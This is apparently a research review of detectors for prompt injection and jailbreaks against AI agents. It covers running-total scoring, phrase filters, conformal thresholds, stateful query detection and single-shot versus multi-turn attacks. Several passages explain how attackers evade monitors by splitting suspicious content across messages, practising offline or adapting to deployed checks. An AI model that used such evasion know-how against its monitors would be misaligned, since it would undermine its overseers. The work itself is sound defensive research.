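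Internal signals may be most useful for attacks that make an agent leave something out, as in the deadline email. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tests injections that made a medical model omit important findings. A judge that read only the model's answers caught 2 of 50 attacks. When it read a text translation of the model's internal state, it caught 49 of 50, with almost no false alarms. With medical images, it caught 4 of 19 attacks from the answers and 18 of 19 from the internal state. The samples are small, and the attackers had not adapted to this kind of monitoring.

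## What a detector learns from a longer conversation

The detectors in the previous section judge one email, page or screenshot at a time. To cover a whole conversation, an operator can score each turn separately and raise an alarm if any score crosses a threshold. This detector keeps no record between turns, so ten slightly suspicious messages count for no more than one. But the chance of a false alarm still grows with the number of turns, as it does with the number of segments when a detector checks every segment of a page.

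A detector that keeps a record of the conversation evaluates the turns together. It can add up their scores, or it can reread the accumulated text whenever a new turn arrives. These methods fail in different ways, and a result for one often doesn't apply to the other.

Nearly all the evidence comes from text conversations in which the user is the attacker. In the bookkeeper's mailbox, the attacker wrote one message out of nine and unrelated people wrote the rest, so a running record may contain much less evidence of the attack.

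### Adding up weak evidence

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. Their detector gives each turn t a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1 and converts it to log-odds:

Λₜ = log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ))

It then updates a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0

Gₜ is the total after turn t, and Gₜ₋₁ is the total before it. The constant κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so Λₜ − κ is the surplus, or how much more suspicious the turn is than usual. The detector raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold A.

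The table shows the running total in three conversations with A = 4:

| Turn | Surplus of 0.8 every turn | The same, except −2 in turn 4 | Surplus of 5 in turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | – |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | – |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 | – |
| 5 | 4.0 (alarm) | 1.2 | – |

A surplus of 0.8 can be a very weak signal. If κ is −4, an ordinary turn has a risk score of about 1.8%, and a turn with a surplus of 0.8 has a score of about 3.9%. Few operators would act on one such turn, but five in a row trigger the alarm. A turn with a surplus of 5 has a risk score of about 73%, which is enough on its own.

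The zero in the formula keeps harmless turns from pushing the total below zero. Without it, 20 turns with a surplus of −0.5 each would bring the total to −10, and an attack would have to add 10 just to bring it back to zero. Even with the zero, an unusually innocent turn can cancel suspicion that has already built up, as the middle column shows.

Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The classical proof assumes that observations are independent and that the change in their distribution is known. Turns in a conversation depend on one another, and an attacker can react to the defence, so the proof is a good reason to try CUSUM but doesn't show that it is optimal here.

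### What the running total changes

Yan and colleagues calculate risk scores from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the total score is close to the alarm threshold, their system also simulates several possible continuations of the conversation. It raises an early alarm if hostile continuations would push the total much higher than harmless ones would.

The main test uses about 30,000 attack conversations, averaging around five turns. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic. The full system caught 88.7% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Without the cumulative sum, the system caught 93.8%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 13.8%. It also raised alarms earlier, on average 1.49 turns before the model complied with the attacker, compared with 1.11 for the full system.

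The running total therefore helped mainly by making the detector wait for more evidence, which is useful when attacks are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 1.1% of alerts would be real with the running total and 0.7% without it, so about 99% of alerts would be false either way.

Whether the warning comes early depends on when the model counts as having complied. Yan and colleagues used three classifiers to judge the model's responses, and counted a response as harmful only if at least two classified it that way. If one is enough, the alarm comes on average 1.53 turns after the model complies, instead of 1.11 turns before. The other methods they compared all raised the alarm even later under that rule.

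The order of the turns contained useful information. Shuffling them reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, and a version that processed each turn independently scored 0.517, close to guessing. But Yan and colleagues tested only one target model, and their risk scores are usable only by operators who can read a model's internal activity.

### Why averaging works badly

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) explains why averaging the scores fails to catch a persistent attacker. An average is simple and doesn't grow with the length of the conversation, but it also doesn't rise when an attacker persists at the same score. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two turns and after 200, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 never goes off.

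Corll's alternative is for filters that must decide quickly without calling another language model. The filter compares each turn with lists of suspicious phrasing, grouped into categories, and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Leaving out two bonuses for particular patterns across turns, the conversation's score is

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

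The peak is the highest score of any single turn, and the filter caps the total at 1. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category now give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, well above the threshold.

The filter caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). The false-alarm rate is fairly convincing because nearly all the harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. The detection rate is less convincing because Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the filter looks for. The filter caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks use innocuous language.

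The formula also lets a lone suspicious turn through by design. If one of four turns scores 0.5, the total is about 0.61, which is below the threshold. Corll's test set labels 60 conversations with a single injected turn as harmless, and the filter passes all of them. This is reasonable when a person happens to use a suspicious phrase once, but a single planted instruction may be the entire attack on an agent reading email.

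Despite its name, the formula also keeps some of the average's weakness. Two matching turns that each score 0.5 in one category give a four-turn conversation a score of 0.725, which is enough to block it. The same two turns give a 20-turn conversation only 0.545, even though the added turns don't make the suspicious ones any safer.

A trained detector can learn which turns to emphasise. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with two stages. The first summarises each turn separately, and the second compares the summaries with one another and can also use individual words from the conversation.

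They tested it on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of which were attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, for an F1 of 0.94. When they replaced the second stage with a plain average of the turn summaries, the detection rate fell to 75.6% and the false-alarm rate rose to 4.6%. Both versions used the same type of first stage, so this is good evidence that how a detector combines turns matters.

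Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, caught 78.3% of attacks with a 5.8% false-alarm rate. Its published precision and detection rate give an F1 of 0.84, although the paper lists 0.87. The comparison with general models is less fair because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 labelled conversations, and much of the harmless test material came from the same public collections as the training data. They removed duplicates, but the detector may still do worse on conversations from elsewhere.

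Their detector would also need changes before it could monitor an agent. It reads at most 256 tokens per turn, or roughly 200 words, and only the latest 24 turns. That is enough for most chat messages but too short for many web pages. An agent could also read a planted instruction at step 3 and act on it at step 40, after the instruction had dropped out of the detector's record.

### Rereading everything so far

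The other way to use history is to give the detector all the text each time. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested their detector, JDPI, with and without this history. JDPI turns text into an embedding and measures whether it lies closer to prototypes (typical examples) of harmful or harmless text.

They replayed 896 text conversations turn by turn and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the detector. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

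| What JDPI reads at each turn | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current message | 168 of 328 (51.2%) | 36 of 568 (6.3%) |
| All the user's messages so far | 72 of 328 (22.0%) | 24 of 568 (4.2%) |

Adding history reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone can't do, so it clearly helped on this test.

The conversation history may help less on other data, because the attackers in this collection encoded their requests and spread them over several turns, so many messages mean little on their own. The benefit also depends on the detector. A classifier that used the same embeddings flagged every conversation, with or without the history. Even with its improved false-alarm rate, JDPI would interrupt more than one in five harmless conversations, which is far too many for everyday use.

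In other tests, more history made detection worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, with and without the earlier turns. They set the threshold in each case so that the classifier wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. When the classifier could read the model's responses, adding history increased the attack success rate on five of six test sets, in one case from 22.6% to 60.6%.

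The large increases were all on the four sets of attacks that language models wrote. On the two sets based on human attacks, the rate changed from 68.5% to 69.7% and from 40.7% to 37.2%. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, provide the most detailed evidence against rereading the whole conversation. They tested GradSafe, a detector that calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely, then compares the direction of that change with the direction typical of unsafe requests. GradSafe was designed for single prompts, so they applied it to different amounts of a conversation and kept the highest score.

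The test used 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, matched to the attacks in length. The table gives the AUROC on two target models:

| User turns scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On Llama, scoring single turns worked best. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which every harmless message in the combined text pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. This fits their results for conversations with at least seven user turns, where scoring two turns at a time gave an AUROC of 0.86 and scoring everything gave 0.74. On Qwen, however, the full history worked best, and no setting was much better than guessing. Dilution therefore plausibly explains the Llama results but is not a general rule.

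Sheta and colleagues combined the text of different turns before scoring it, so their study is evidence against only that way of using history. The cumulative sum adds up separate scores for each turn, which prevents harmless text from other turns from diluting a turn's score.

But a running total couldn't have helped the detector in another of their tests. On 149 successful attacks by an automated attacker, the AUROC was 0.50 for single turns and 0.305 for three turns together. A figure below 0.5 means the attacks tended to look safer than ordinary conversations. The harmful content usually appeared in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't read. If every turn of an attack scores below the harmless average, each surplus is negative and the running total stays at zero.

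### Harmless conversations that are too easy

Sheta and colleagues also ran the test with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel. The AUROC for three turns together was 0.98, compared with 0.76 on the real conversations. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 8.7% of them, but it flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

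Real users write about upsetting subjects, play roles and paste in strange text. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues kept because a deployed detector would encounter them too. A few of the alarms counted as false may have been justified, but that can't explain a false alarm rate above 90%.

This is a reason for caution about SafeDream, whose harmless conversations came from GPT-4o. A running total may be especially sensitive to the problem because errors in κ accumulate. Suppose an operator sets κ using polite artificial conversations, and real users' turns score 0.5 higher on average. Each harmless turn then adds about 0.5 to the total, which reaches a threshold of 4 after eight turns. A detector that scores turns separately would make the same error on each turn, but the errors wouldn't accumulate.

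### A guarantee and what it assumes

Zhang and colleagues deal with the choice of threshold in a different way. Conf-Guard takes any score that a detector updates during a conversation and stops the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The operator first chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop in time. Conf-Guard then sets the threshold using n example attacks, labelled with the turn at which each succeeded. It picks the least strict threshold that stops at least this share of the examples in time:

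(n + 1)γ / n

With 60 examples and γ = 0.9, the required share is 91.5%, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. The margin above 90% accounts for the next attack not being among the examples. The probability of stopping a new attack before the user sees an unsafe response is then at least 90%, regardless of how good the underlying detector is.

The guarantee assumes that the new attack and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt during it. But attackers' overall behavior must not change after the operator sets the threshold.

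The guarantee assumes that new attacks come from the same pool as those used to set the threshold, and real attacks may not. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, the guarantee usually held but sometimes failed. An attacker who studies the deployed system to find what it misses is no longer drawing from the original pool. Nasr and colleagues exposed the same problem in fixed test sets.

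The guarantee also covers only attacks, so a system that stopped every conversation before it started would satisfy it. The share of harmless conversations stopped by mistake depends on the detector and can be high. On one set based on human attacks, against a model prompted to be unusually compliant, the best version of Conf-Guard let 47.2% of attacks succeed when it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, and 19.1% when it wrongly stopped 15%. Stopping 90% of those attacks would mean wrongly stopping even more harmless conversations.

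### Records that outlast a conversation

A conversation-level detector normally keeps no information from earlier conversations. This matters if an attacker can work out an attack in one conversation and use a shorter form of it in another.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) studied how much of its earlier history a multi-turn attack still needs once someone has found it. On average, roughly half of the attacker's queries recovered the same progress. The attacks had at most five turns. The finding applies to repeating a known attack, which may take far fewer queries than finding it, since the earlier queries may have been essential for discovering the later ones.

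A shorter attack adds less evidence to a running total. In the earlier example, five turns with a surplus of 0.8 each raised the alarm, but three such turns would bring the total to only 2.4. The missing evidence would be in the conversation where the attacker developed the attack, so a detector would need a record that covers both conversations.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of a defence called TurnGate, which decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. Some versions learned from the consequences of a decision many turns later, and others only from its immediate result. Learning from later consequences seemed to help when all versions used the same fixed threshold, but the difference almost disappeared when each version had its own threshold. Every version read the same dialogue and only the training feedback differed, so this result doesn't show that a detector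 can ignore history.

Keeping a record for each user is an older idea than today's chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applied it to online image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside such a classifier may have to send it many slightly different versions of a picture to learn which changes affect the answer. Each picture may look harmless, but the series is suspicious because ordinary users rarely send hundreds of near-copies.

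Their detector stores an embedding of every recent picture from an account. For a new picture x, it calculates the average distance to the k most similar stored pictures:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

E(x) is the embedding of the new picture, and the sum runs over those k stored pictures xⱼ. If d(x) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained the embedding to place pictures that look alike close together, because a comparison of pixels would be easy to evade with a small rotation, which changes most of them.

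They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures arriving in random order. Unlike most later work, they measured success by how many accounts an attacker has to open before finding a working attack, because the operator closes an account after each detection. If every account requires a credit card or phone number, even a detector that can't stop the attack can make it expensive.

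The detector can't catch an attack that someone prepares offline. An attacker can develop a picture on a similar model and send only the finished version, once, so there is no series of queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with a defence against such transferred attacks.

*Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a competing detector, points out further limits of the 2019 system, which worked only on small datasets and cleared its record after each detection. In *Blacklight*'s tests, the 2019 system flagged only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue.

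*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the difficulty goes beyond one design, and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. These detectors flag queries that are too similar to each other, and a looser standard for similarity catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. Work on the approach continued because, as *AdvQDet* (2024) notes, attackers who learn from a model's answers still have to send it many similar queries.

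The similarity test would be hard to apply directly to an agent's screenshots. An agent that opens nine emails and returns to the inbox after each one produces nearly identical screenshots during normal work. A threshold based on unrelated photographs in random order would probably flag the bookkeeper's agent long before the last email.

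## Are single-shot attacks harder to catch than multi-turn ones?

A detector that keeps a record can add up signs that are too weak to act on one at a time. An attack delivered in a single input gives it much less to add up, which suggests that single-shot attacks should be the hardest to catch. The full argument has four premises:

1. Evidence of an attack grows with the number of observations.
2. A single-shot attack gives the defender only one observation.
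3. The attacker prepares out of sight, so failed tries never reach the defender's logs.
4. Injected content comes from a third party, so there is no account history to examine.

If all four premises are true, a defender who accepts the same false-alarm rate for both kinds of attack will catch a smaller share of the single-shot ones. But each premise has exceptions. The argument is strongest for a well-tested message to one victim whose agent has to take only one ordinary-looking action. It is much weaker for an email that goes to thousands of people or asks for something unusual.

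### When more messages mean more evidence

A simple model shows when extra messages help the defender. Suppose a detector gives each message a suspicion score. The scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each attack message scores d higher on average. If the detector adds the scores of n independent messages, the attack raises the total by nd, while the random spread of the total grows only to √n. Measured in standard deviations, the attack's signal is

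nd / √n = d√n

Five messages that are each as suspicious as a single-shot attack therefore give about 2.2 times the signal. But the attacker decides how suspicious each message is. If the attack contains a fixed amount of suspicious material D, and the attacker divides it evenly over n messages, each one carries D/n and the combined signal is

D / √n

This is smaller than D, so dividing the material makes the attack harder to catch even for a detector that remembers everything.

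The table gives detection rates under this model. In every case, the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations of the same length.

| Attack | Each message judged separately | Scores added |
|---|---|---|
| One message, d = 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Five messages, d = 1.5 each | 36% | 85% |
| Five messages, d = 0.6 each (3 divided by five) | 6% | 16% |

With d = 1.5, the five-message attack is easier to catch than the single message if the detector adds up the messages' scores, and much harder if it doesn't. With d = 0.6, the single message is easier to catch either way.

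Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, and together they can show signs that no single message does, such as a steady drift towards a forbidden subject. These signs help only a detector that measures them, and a phrase filter like Corll's can't track a conversation's direction.

### How much a single input has to contain

A single-shot attack usually has to include the whole request. In the mailbox example, the newsletter must specify which document the agent should find and where to send it. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot over several turns can instead ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time. All else being equal, the single input should therefore contain stronger signs of an attack than any one of those turns.

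How much an instruction stands out depends on the attacker's goal. An instruction to send a bank statement to an unknown address looks strange in a newsletter, while getting an agent to mark an email as read requires very little, and the request would be normal in an inbox.

Detection rates reported so far run from zero to nearly 100% for attacks delivered in one input and from zero to over 90% for multi-turn ones. This variation within each kind is far larger than any plausible difference between them, and the lowest rates are mostly for attacks that closely resemble ordinary content. The tests used different detectors, data and false-alarm rates, so comparing their averages can't show which kind is harder to catch. The results do suggest that, for an operator, how ordinary an attack looks is a better guide to the risk of missing it than how many messages it takes.

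### What the agent does afterwards

In 2025, researchers redirected phone agents with a single exposure that ordinary users were unlikely to see. Someone watching only the screen would have at most one brief chance to notice it. But the agent still has to carry out the attacker's request, and each action it takes gives another chance to detect the attack.

In the mailbox example, the agent searches for a bank statement and then forwards it. The search comes before any harm, so a program that compares actions with the user's request has two chances to stop the attack. It has only one chance to stop the attack on the deadline email, because marking the email as read is the harmful action. Anything that happens later can help an investigator but can't prevent the harm.

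Anthropic's tests of browser agents show how much difference these extra observations could make. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 129 browser scenarios with ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic ran them with and without a set of safeguards called auto mode. One part of auto mode checks incoming content for injected instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios with a success |
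|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

All three models were using extended thinking, which lets them reason before they answer. The figures for Opus 4.8 are better evidence about the safeguards than the zero for Opus 5, because far more attacks worked on Opus 4.8 when it was unprotected. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without auto mode, and one succeeded with it. A defender can therefore stop nearly all of a collection of injections without seeing a long history of the attacker's behaviour.

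The test doesn't separate the effect of checking actions from the effect of checking incoming content. It also lacks a false-alarm rate, so auto mode might have interrupted many legitimate tasks too. Attackers who could practise against auto mode would probably do better.

### Preparation has to transfer

An attacker who practises in private and sends only the version that worked leaves only one attempt in the defender's logs. This advantage may shrink if the victim's agent uses a different model from the one the attacker practised on.

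Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a direct test of this. Attackers developed injections against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on its newer models in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, the injections succeeded in 6.04% of attempts on Fable 5, 2.64% on Fable 5.1, 2.09% on Opus 5 and 0.28% on Sonnet 5. The success rate on Fable 5 was thus about 20 times that on Sonnet 5.

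The attacker may not know which model will process the attack. When certain safety classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the browser attempts, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successes. The attacks worked about 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 took over and just under 1% of the time when there was no switch. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of request that trigger the switch. Still, it isn't surprising that the attacks worked better on Opus 4.8, since it is the immediate successor of the practice model.

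Very thorough preparation can overcome much of this difficulty. Gray Swan, the company behind the large injection competition, also makes an automated attacker called Shade. Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Against Opus 5 with thinking but no injection protections, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the newer one in 90.93%. Some of these requests went to Opus 4.8, but the newer version also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

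With a 91% success rate, an attacker loses very little by having only one try. But Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. A stranger writing to the bookkeeper wouldn't know the exact request, the other emails in the inbox or the agent's instructions. Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive" for this reason, and the result is a better guide to what an insider could achieve than to how well ordinary email fraud would work.

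In the same experiment, Anthropic added a check on the content that Opus 5 was about to read, and the newer attacker's success rate fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of about 80%. For Sonnet 5, it fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, or about 19%. This suggests that checking a single input can stop most of a set of attacks, but the result depends heavily on the combination of attack, model and detector.

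### The same attack in many inboxes

An outsider who sends a newsletter has no account with the agent's provider, so the provider can't look for earlier failed attempts under that person's name. It may still have records on the sender's email address or website, and a message that claims to come from a regular supplier but arrives from a new address is suspicious regardless of its content. An attacker who takes over the supplier's real email account avoids that suspicion because the message comes from the usual address.

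A provider can also compare activity across users. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. This makes injections easy to repeat, but it also gives the provider up to a thousand observations of an attack that each victim sees only once. One agent forwarding a file to an unfamiliar address may be doing what its user wants, but if 40 agents forward files to the same unfamiliar address within an hour, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

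Running the same detector on identical copies adds little, because it will probably make the same mistake each time. The agents' actions and users' reports are more useful, since they can differ from one victim to the next. But the first victims have already suffered harm by the time a pattern appears. Suppose each victim has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the attack, and the provider acts after three reports. On average, the attack will have reached

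3 / 0.05 = 60

victims by then. If the agents' final answers conceal the harm well enough to reduce the reporting rate to 1%, the average rises to 300.

Pooling also requires access to many users' traffic. A company that runs its own agent sees only its own traffic, and privacy rules may prevent a provider from comparing customers' emails. If an attack is written for one bookkeeper, there are no similar attacks to pool it with, so the argument that single-shot attacks are harder to catch is strongest for targeted fraud.

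### Are multi-turn attacks just repeated attempts?

The comparison so far has treated a multi-turn attack as one attack spread over several messages. Yang and colleagues found that it may be closer to several attacks in a row. According to Corll's account of their work, multi-turn jailbreaks behave approximately like repeated single-turn attempts, and the success rate after k attempts follows

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

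Here A is the limit the success rate approaches, B sets how far below that limit it starts, and c sets how quickly the gap closes. Each further attempt raises the success rate by less than the one before.

Corll also cites the study for success rates above 70% against models hardened to resist single-turn attacks. That sounds like evidence for the power of gradual persuasion, but repetition alone could produce it. If each message had an independent 22% chance of success, five messages would succeed

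1 − (1 − 0.22)^5 ≈ 71%

of the time.

If Yang and colleagues are right, persistence is a better warning sign than escalation. Corll's filter tests for persistence by measuring how many three-word sequences consecutive user messages share. If at least three consecutive pairs of messages overlap by more than half, the filter adds 0.7 to the conversation's score. It blocks conversations at 0.7, so four consecutive messages this similar are enough alone to trigger a block. The test misses attackers who reword each attempt thoroughly.

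Other results appear to favour multi-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, finds that they succeed more often on the first try than single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. But a "try" can be a conversation of up to six turns, so the multi-turn attacker sends more messages. The two sets also differ in more than length, because a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts.

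*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one multi-turn method may succeed more often than another because it writes better prompts, chooses better moments to change direction, or simply searches for longer. Comparing a five-turn conversation with the best of five separate prompts would at least equalise the number of messages.

Anthropic's election tests show a similar gap that is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response to all 300 harmful single-turn requests, but responded appropriately in only 91% of 120 multi-turn conversations in which simulated users gradually escalated their demands. The requests and scoring differed between the two tests, so the nine-point gap can't be attributed to the extra turns.

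All of these studies measure whether an attack works, not whether a detector would notice it. They also involve users attacking a model directly. Corll wrote in March 2026 that public collections of prompt injections contain only single-turn attacks, while the multi-turn collections consist of attempts to obtain harmful content. Comparing published detection rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks therefore often means comparing outsiders who hijack an agent with users who want forbidden information.

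### What an attacker with one try gives up

Retrying helps attackers. The table shows how often they succeeded in one attempt and at least once in several. Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards were tested without special protections against prompt injection.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
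| Claude Opus 4.8 | Graphical interface | 7.14% | 50% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Graphical interface | 0.18% | 7% in 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Graphical interface | 0.07% | 14% in 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 3.6% in 10; 4.8% in 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 0.7% in 10; 1.0% in 15 |

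The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The rest come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

Limiting the attacker to one attempt cut the chance of success by more than three quarters in every row. For Opus 5 on the larger Gray Swan test, the chance was 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with 15. An attacker who tries only once, to avoid leaving a trail of failures, is therefore much less likely to succeed, unless private practice makes up for the lost attempts.

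The graphical-interface test is small, so small differences in its results mean little. Anthropic's recent cards use 14 scenarios, and the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 successes out of 14. VentureBeat's figure with safeguards, 57.1%, matches eight. Each scenario changes the rate by about seven points, so Fable 5.1's 14% is not meaningfully worse than Opus 5's 7%. The drop from 11 successes to one or two is much larger and probably reflects a real improvement.

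The result also depends on which attacks a test includes. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and added hundreds of new attacks. Anthropic had also started to include cases where an older model answers in place of the newer one. A 2% success rate against Opus 5 therefore means little without the test and the number of attempts.

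Newer models seem to have kept up the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, indicates that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 improved too. Fable 5.1 has also had a successor since November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

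The results for Opus 4.5 also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If each attempt had a separate 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but the reported figures are 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are probably easy to break and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely facing a hard one.

Yang and colleagues' formula matches these three figures if A and B are both about 0.63 and c is about 0.076. The match is weak evidence for the formula, because three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points on a rising, flattening curve. The formula does give a success rate near zero for zero attempts, as it should. On this curve, an attacker reaches half the maximum success rate after about nine attempts and gains little after 50.

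Real attackers also risk discovery each time they fail, as Anthropic notes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender notices a failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s = 0.4%, Opus 5's rate for one attempt on the larger test, the results are:

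| Chance that the defender notices a failure | Attacker's eventual chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 10% | 3.9% |

If defenders notice one failure in ten, an attacker with unlimited attempts is less likely to succeed than one with 15 attempts that nobody notices. The formula assumes that s stays constant, so it overstates the attacker's chances, especially in the first row, when some scenarios are nearly unbreakable.

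This gives defenders a reason to care about failed attacks. An agent that silently ignores an injected instruction protects its user that time, but the attacker can try again at almost no risk. If the agent reports the instruction, as both assistants did with the extra problem in Howard's quiz, the defender can block the sender. Reporting doesn't stop attackers from testing on their own copy of a model, so it would push careful attackers to prepare privately and deliver the attack only once.

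### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair comparison would give three groups of attackers the same goals, the same target agent and the same amount of practice on a stand-in model. The first group would send a single prepared email. The second would send five prepared emails without seeing any response. The third would also send five, but could adjust each one after seeing what the agent did with the previous one.

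The group that can't adjust its emails is essential for telling whether a difference between one message and five comes from the number of attempts or from the attacker's ability to adapt, which is the question Yang and colleagues' finding raises.

The harmless comparison data should come from real mailboxes and include both tasks in which an ordinary sender writes once and tasks in which the sender writes five times. The researchers would set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless tasks of each kind. If they set the rate per message instead, they would allow about five times as many false alarms in the five-email tasks, which would make the detector look better at catching five-email attacks.

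Several observers should judge the same runs: a detector that reads each email separately, one that keeps a record, a program that checks actions, a person who reads only the final answer, and a provider that can compare many users. The main result for each observer would be the share of attacks that cause harm before that observer detects them. The researchers should also report success and detection rates separately. Otherwise, an attack that rarely works could seem stealthy because it rarely causes harm, or a detector could get credit for flagging attacks that the agent would have ignored.

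Attackers should then get a second round in which they know how the detectors work. In the first round, a detector might catch more five-email attacks only because nobody had tried to keep each email's score low. The model at the start of this section shows how much keeping those scores low could change the result.

The experiment would need about 290 successful attacks in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. At Opus 5's rate of 0.4% per attempt, getting that many successes with single emails would take more than 70,000 emails. The researchers could use a more vulnerable agent or better-prepared attackers, but they would then have to check whether the result also applies to stronger agents. Measuring the 1% false-alarm rate is easier, since 3,000 harmless tasks would be enough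 to estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points.

If observers caught the single emails least often even after the attackers had adapted, that would directly support the claim that single-shot attacks are stealthier. If they caught both five-email groups equally often, and more often than the single emails, the number of emails would explain the difference better than the back-and-forth of a conversation. The result could easily differ between observers. A detector that keeps a record of earlier emails might miss the single email most often, while one that reads each email separately might miss the five adjusted emails most often.

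## What an unnoticed attack does to a deployed system

If the bookkeeper happens to notice the agent forwarding the bank statement, they can stop the session before the agent does anything else and try to undo the damage. They can also warn colleagues about the newsletter and send a copy to the agent's developer, who can use it to fix the weakness. If nobody notices the attack, none of this happens, and the outsider can use the same newsletter on someone else.

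### What detection makes possible

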